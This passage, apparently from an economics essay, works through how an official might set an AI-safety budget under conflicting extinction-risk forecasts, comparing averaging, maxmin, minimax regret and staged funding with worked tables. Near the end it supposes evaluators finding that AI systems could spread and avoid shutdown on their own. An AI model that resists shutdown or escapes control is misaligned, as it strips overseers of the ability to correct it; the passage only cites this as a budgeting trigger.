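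Jones's best-known figure, 8.1% of GDP, is the average of the best budgets for 10 million randomly drawn sets of inputs. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the mitigable share from 0 to 1, the effectiveness of spending from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely. Jones calculated the best budget for each set as though the planner knew those inputs exactly.

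The 8.1% is the average of what planners would spend if each knew the right inputs, and a third of them would spend nothing. A real planner has to choose one budget before learning which inputs are right. The average also gives a draw in which safety spending achieves almost nothing the same weight as one in which it would save millions of lives.

An uninformed planner should choose the budget with the highest average wellbeing across all the draws. The planner can replace the baseline risk, the mitigable share and the value of life with their means, because they enter as a product and Jones draws them independently. Effectiveness and timing are inside the exponential, so the planner has to average over them numerically, which gives a best budget of about 10.6% of GDP. This is higher than Jones's 8.1% but well below the 15.8% that the model gives at its starting values, which are close to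 the means of the ranges.

| | Risk from 0% to 2% | Risk from 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate budgets | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Share of runs with no spending | 33.1% | 12.8% |
| Share of runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Best single budget, one year's cost | about 10.6% | about 27% |
| Budget at the starting values and the mean risk, one year's cost | 15.8% | 32.6% |
| Best single budget, every year's cost | 0 | about 4% |

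The last row matters most to the official. Once the planner counts the cost of every year until the danger comes, the first dollar buys about 49 cents' worth of safety if the risk is between 0% and 2%, so the best single budget is zero. If the range extends to 10%, the best budget is positive because the mean risk is then 5%. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore not in itself a reason to spend less. The best budget depends on how high the range extends, and Jones chose both ranges by judgement.

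### If the official trusts none of the probabilities

Averaging requires weights, and the official may have no good reason to choose 50% over 20%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to a similar practice in analyzing surveys that many people did not answer. Statisticians often assume a probability distribution for the missing answers, although they commonly have little credible basis for choosing one. Dominitz and Manski call conclusions that rest on such assumptions "incredible certitude". Their objection applies to the 12.7% figure, which depends on an arbitrary equal weighting, and also to the AI Impacts surveys, where most of the people invited did not take part.

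Many people would rather bet on a draw from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls than on a draw from a bag with an unknown mix of the two, whichever colour wins. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Lashkari, commenting on Jones's paper, asked whether the planner should be ambiguity-averse and wrote down the usual rule for it, maxmin. Under this rule, the planner lists every probability that seems credible, finds each budget's worst result under any of them, and picks the budget whose worst result is best.

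The maxmin rule is meant for an official who can't decide whom to trust, but in Jones's model it bases the budget entirely on the most pessimistic forecast. Extinction is worse than survival at every level of spending, so the worst case is always the highest probability on the list. With 0.38%, 5% and 25% on the list, the budget is 25.5% of GDP, the same as if the official had asked only the safety leaders. Adding the highest individual answer at their summit, 95%, would raise the budget to about 39% of GDP on the word of one person.

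If the official also doubts that safety spending works, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce. Any spending would then be wasted, so maxmin recommends a budget of zero. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) finds the same in a model of a company deciding whether to fund a project of unknown productivity. In the model, a company that judges by worst-case profit never invests, however good the project may turn out to be. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives an investment example in which the worst-case investor acts as though the average return were the value closest to zero in the credible range. The paper calls this overly conservative.

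A cautious official could therefore justify spending a quarter of GDP or nothing, depending on whether they list doubts only about the danger or also about whether safety spending works. They would do better to say openly how much extra weight the high risk estimates should get.

### The regret from each budget

Regret is a less one-sided way to judge a budget without weights. A budget's regret is how much worse it does than the best budget would have done, given the true risk. The minimax-regret rule picks the budget whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maxmin, although the two agree only in special cases. A terrible outcome that no budget could have prevented still influences the choice under maxmin, but not under minimax regret, because the loss would have been the same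 with any budget.

With all ten years of payments counted, the net benefit of spending a share s of GDP, in years of consumption per person, is:

61 · δ0 · (1 − exp(−6.93s)) − 10s ÷ (1 − s)

The 61 is half of the 122 years a remaining life is worth, because spending can remove only half of the risk. If the true risk is 25%, a budget of 8.3% buys safety worth 6.7 years at a cost of 0.9 years, so its net benefit is 5.8 years. The best budget at that risk is 25.5%, which has a net benefit of 9.2 years. The regret from spending 8.3% is therefore 3.5 years, which differs from 9.2 minus 5.8 because of rounding.

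| Budget, share of GDP a year | Regret if the risk is 0.38% | Regret if it is 5% | Regret if it is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 8.3% | 0.8 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 13.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 18.4% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 25.5% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 3.2 |

If the safety leaders are right, spending nothing costs each person 9.2 years of consumption, or more than $500,000. If the superforecasters are right, spending a quarter of GDP costs each person 3.2 years, or about $180,000. If the official had to choose one of the three groups' budgets, minimax regret would narrowly favour the safety leaders' 25.5% of GDP over the machine-learning researchers' 8.3%. If the official could choose any budget, they should spend 13.7% under the same rule, because the regret is then equal whether the safety leaders or the superforecasters are right.

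A planner who gave the safety leaders 32% of the weight and the superforecasters 68% would spend the same 13.7%. The rule therefore still weights the groups, but the weights come from how bad each of the two mistakes would be rather than from the official's opinion of the forecasters. Estimates in the middle, such as the machine-learning researchers' 5%, have no effect on the choice, because the largest regret for any budget always occurs at the highest or lowest risk on the list. The budget therefore depends largely on which extreme estimates are judged credible.

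Using the groups' ten-year extinction risks of 0.009% and 3.1% gives a very different result. The largest regret from spending nothing is then only 0.05 years of consumption, or about $2,700 per person. Spending 3.1% of GDP, the best budget under the safety leaders' estimate, has a regret of 0.32 years if the superforecasters are right, so overspending is now the larger mistake. The minimax-regret budget is about 0.4% of GDP, or around $110 billion a year for the United States. This is close to the third of 1% of GDP that Jones calls "straightforward to justify", although Jones reaches that figure by a different method. But its largest regret, 0.04 years, is hardly lower than that of spending nothing, so the case for it is weak.

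### Spending in stages

The models set one budget for the whole decade, but a government passes a budget every year. Lashkari suggested replacing Jones's single choice with a series of decisions, made as information about the danger arrives. The official can then start with spending that doesn't depend on the dispute, pay for evidence about the dispute, and decide the rest later.

The official can fund some programmes without deciding which group to believe, because they pass the break-even test on every group's estimate. On the superforecasters' own dates, with a ten-year extinction risk of 0.009%, a $1 billion programme has to remove about one part in 300 of the risk to be worth its cost to the United States. A reduction that large is credible for few proposals, but a $10 million programme has to remove only one part in 30,000. Programmes that also prevent other harms, such as cyberattacks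 or engineered pandemics, can pass partly because of those benefits.

Many more programmes are worth funding on the safety leaders' estimate but not on the superforecasters', and for these the type of average matters again. A programme that costs $1 billion and removes one ten-thousandth of the risk is worth $5.3 billion at the arithmetic mean of the two ten-year estimates (1.6%), but about $580 million at the geometric mean (0.17%). If we accept the argument for the arithmetic mean, the official should fund the programme, but in instalments, because the decision depends on the weights and on an untested claim about the programme's effectiveness.

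Information has value only if it could change what the official does. With equal weights and the ten-year estimates, the optimal general budget is zero, and it stays at zero until the safety leaders' weight passes about 76%. A study that moved that weight from 50% to 60% would not change the general budget, though it might change whether a single programme is funded.

Stronger evidence could be very valuable. Suppose researchers could run a test that has a 50% chance of a worrying result if the safety leaders are right and a 5% chance if the superforecasters are. A worrying result would raise the safety leaders' weight from 50% to 91% and the mean risk to 2.8%, which supports a budget of 2.1% of GDP. After accounting for the official's 27.5% expected chance of that result, the test is worth about $315 per American, or $107 billion in total, much more than any evaluation of AI systems is likely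 to cost.

Such a test is hard to find. The best question the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023 would, on average, narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried expert by only about 5%. Evidence on whether safety programmes work may be easier to get, and it would help even if the groups never agreed about the danger. It would also be cheap to ask members of every group to estimate the risk of extinction within ten years, with and without a particular programme.

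An official who saves most of the budget until the danger is obvious may also get much less safety for the money. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory, safety research does more good when it comes early, because the knowledge protects people through all the later, more dangerous stages. Spending more at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while devoting a constant share of computing power to safety, at the same cost to customers, lowers it only to 57.7%. The shortage of senior researchers is another reason not to wait, since training them takes years.

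Gan also applied the minimax-regret rule to 13 accounts of how safety research works. The regulator has to fix the shares of computing power before learning which account is true. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't make AI more capable, the chosen rule leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a rule of the same kind. Where safety work does make AI more capable, the gap is between 7 and 11 points. Anyone setting a budget in stages should therefore find out early whether a programme advances capabilities, and can leave finer questions about how productive the research is until later.

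The official should also decide in advance which observations would change the budget, because a written rule makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. In the investment example from *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, a minimax-regret policy relied too heavily on early returns and failed to adapt when conditions changed. People do this too, and both sides in the 2023 project expected to take cues from their own group when interpreting new evidence.

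One such rule could require the official to reassess every rejected programme at ten times the old risk if METR found that AI systems could spread and avoid shutdown on their own, because the sceptics would then raise their estimate about tenfold. Under another, the treasury would prepare a general budget instead of judging proposals one at a time if the weighted mean of the ten-year estimates passed 2.4%.

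Other observations should lower spending. The safety leaders' median date for AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs is 2033. If 2033 ended and such systems still looked distant, the official would stop using the early dates behind the 3.1% and return to the 0.87% from spreading the risk evenly. At equal weights, every programme's value would fall by almost three-quarters, and any that no longer passed the test would lose its next instalment.
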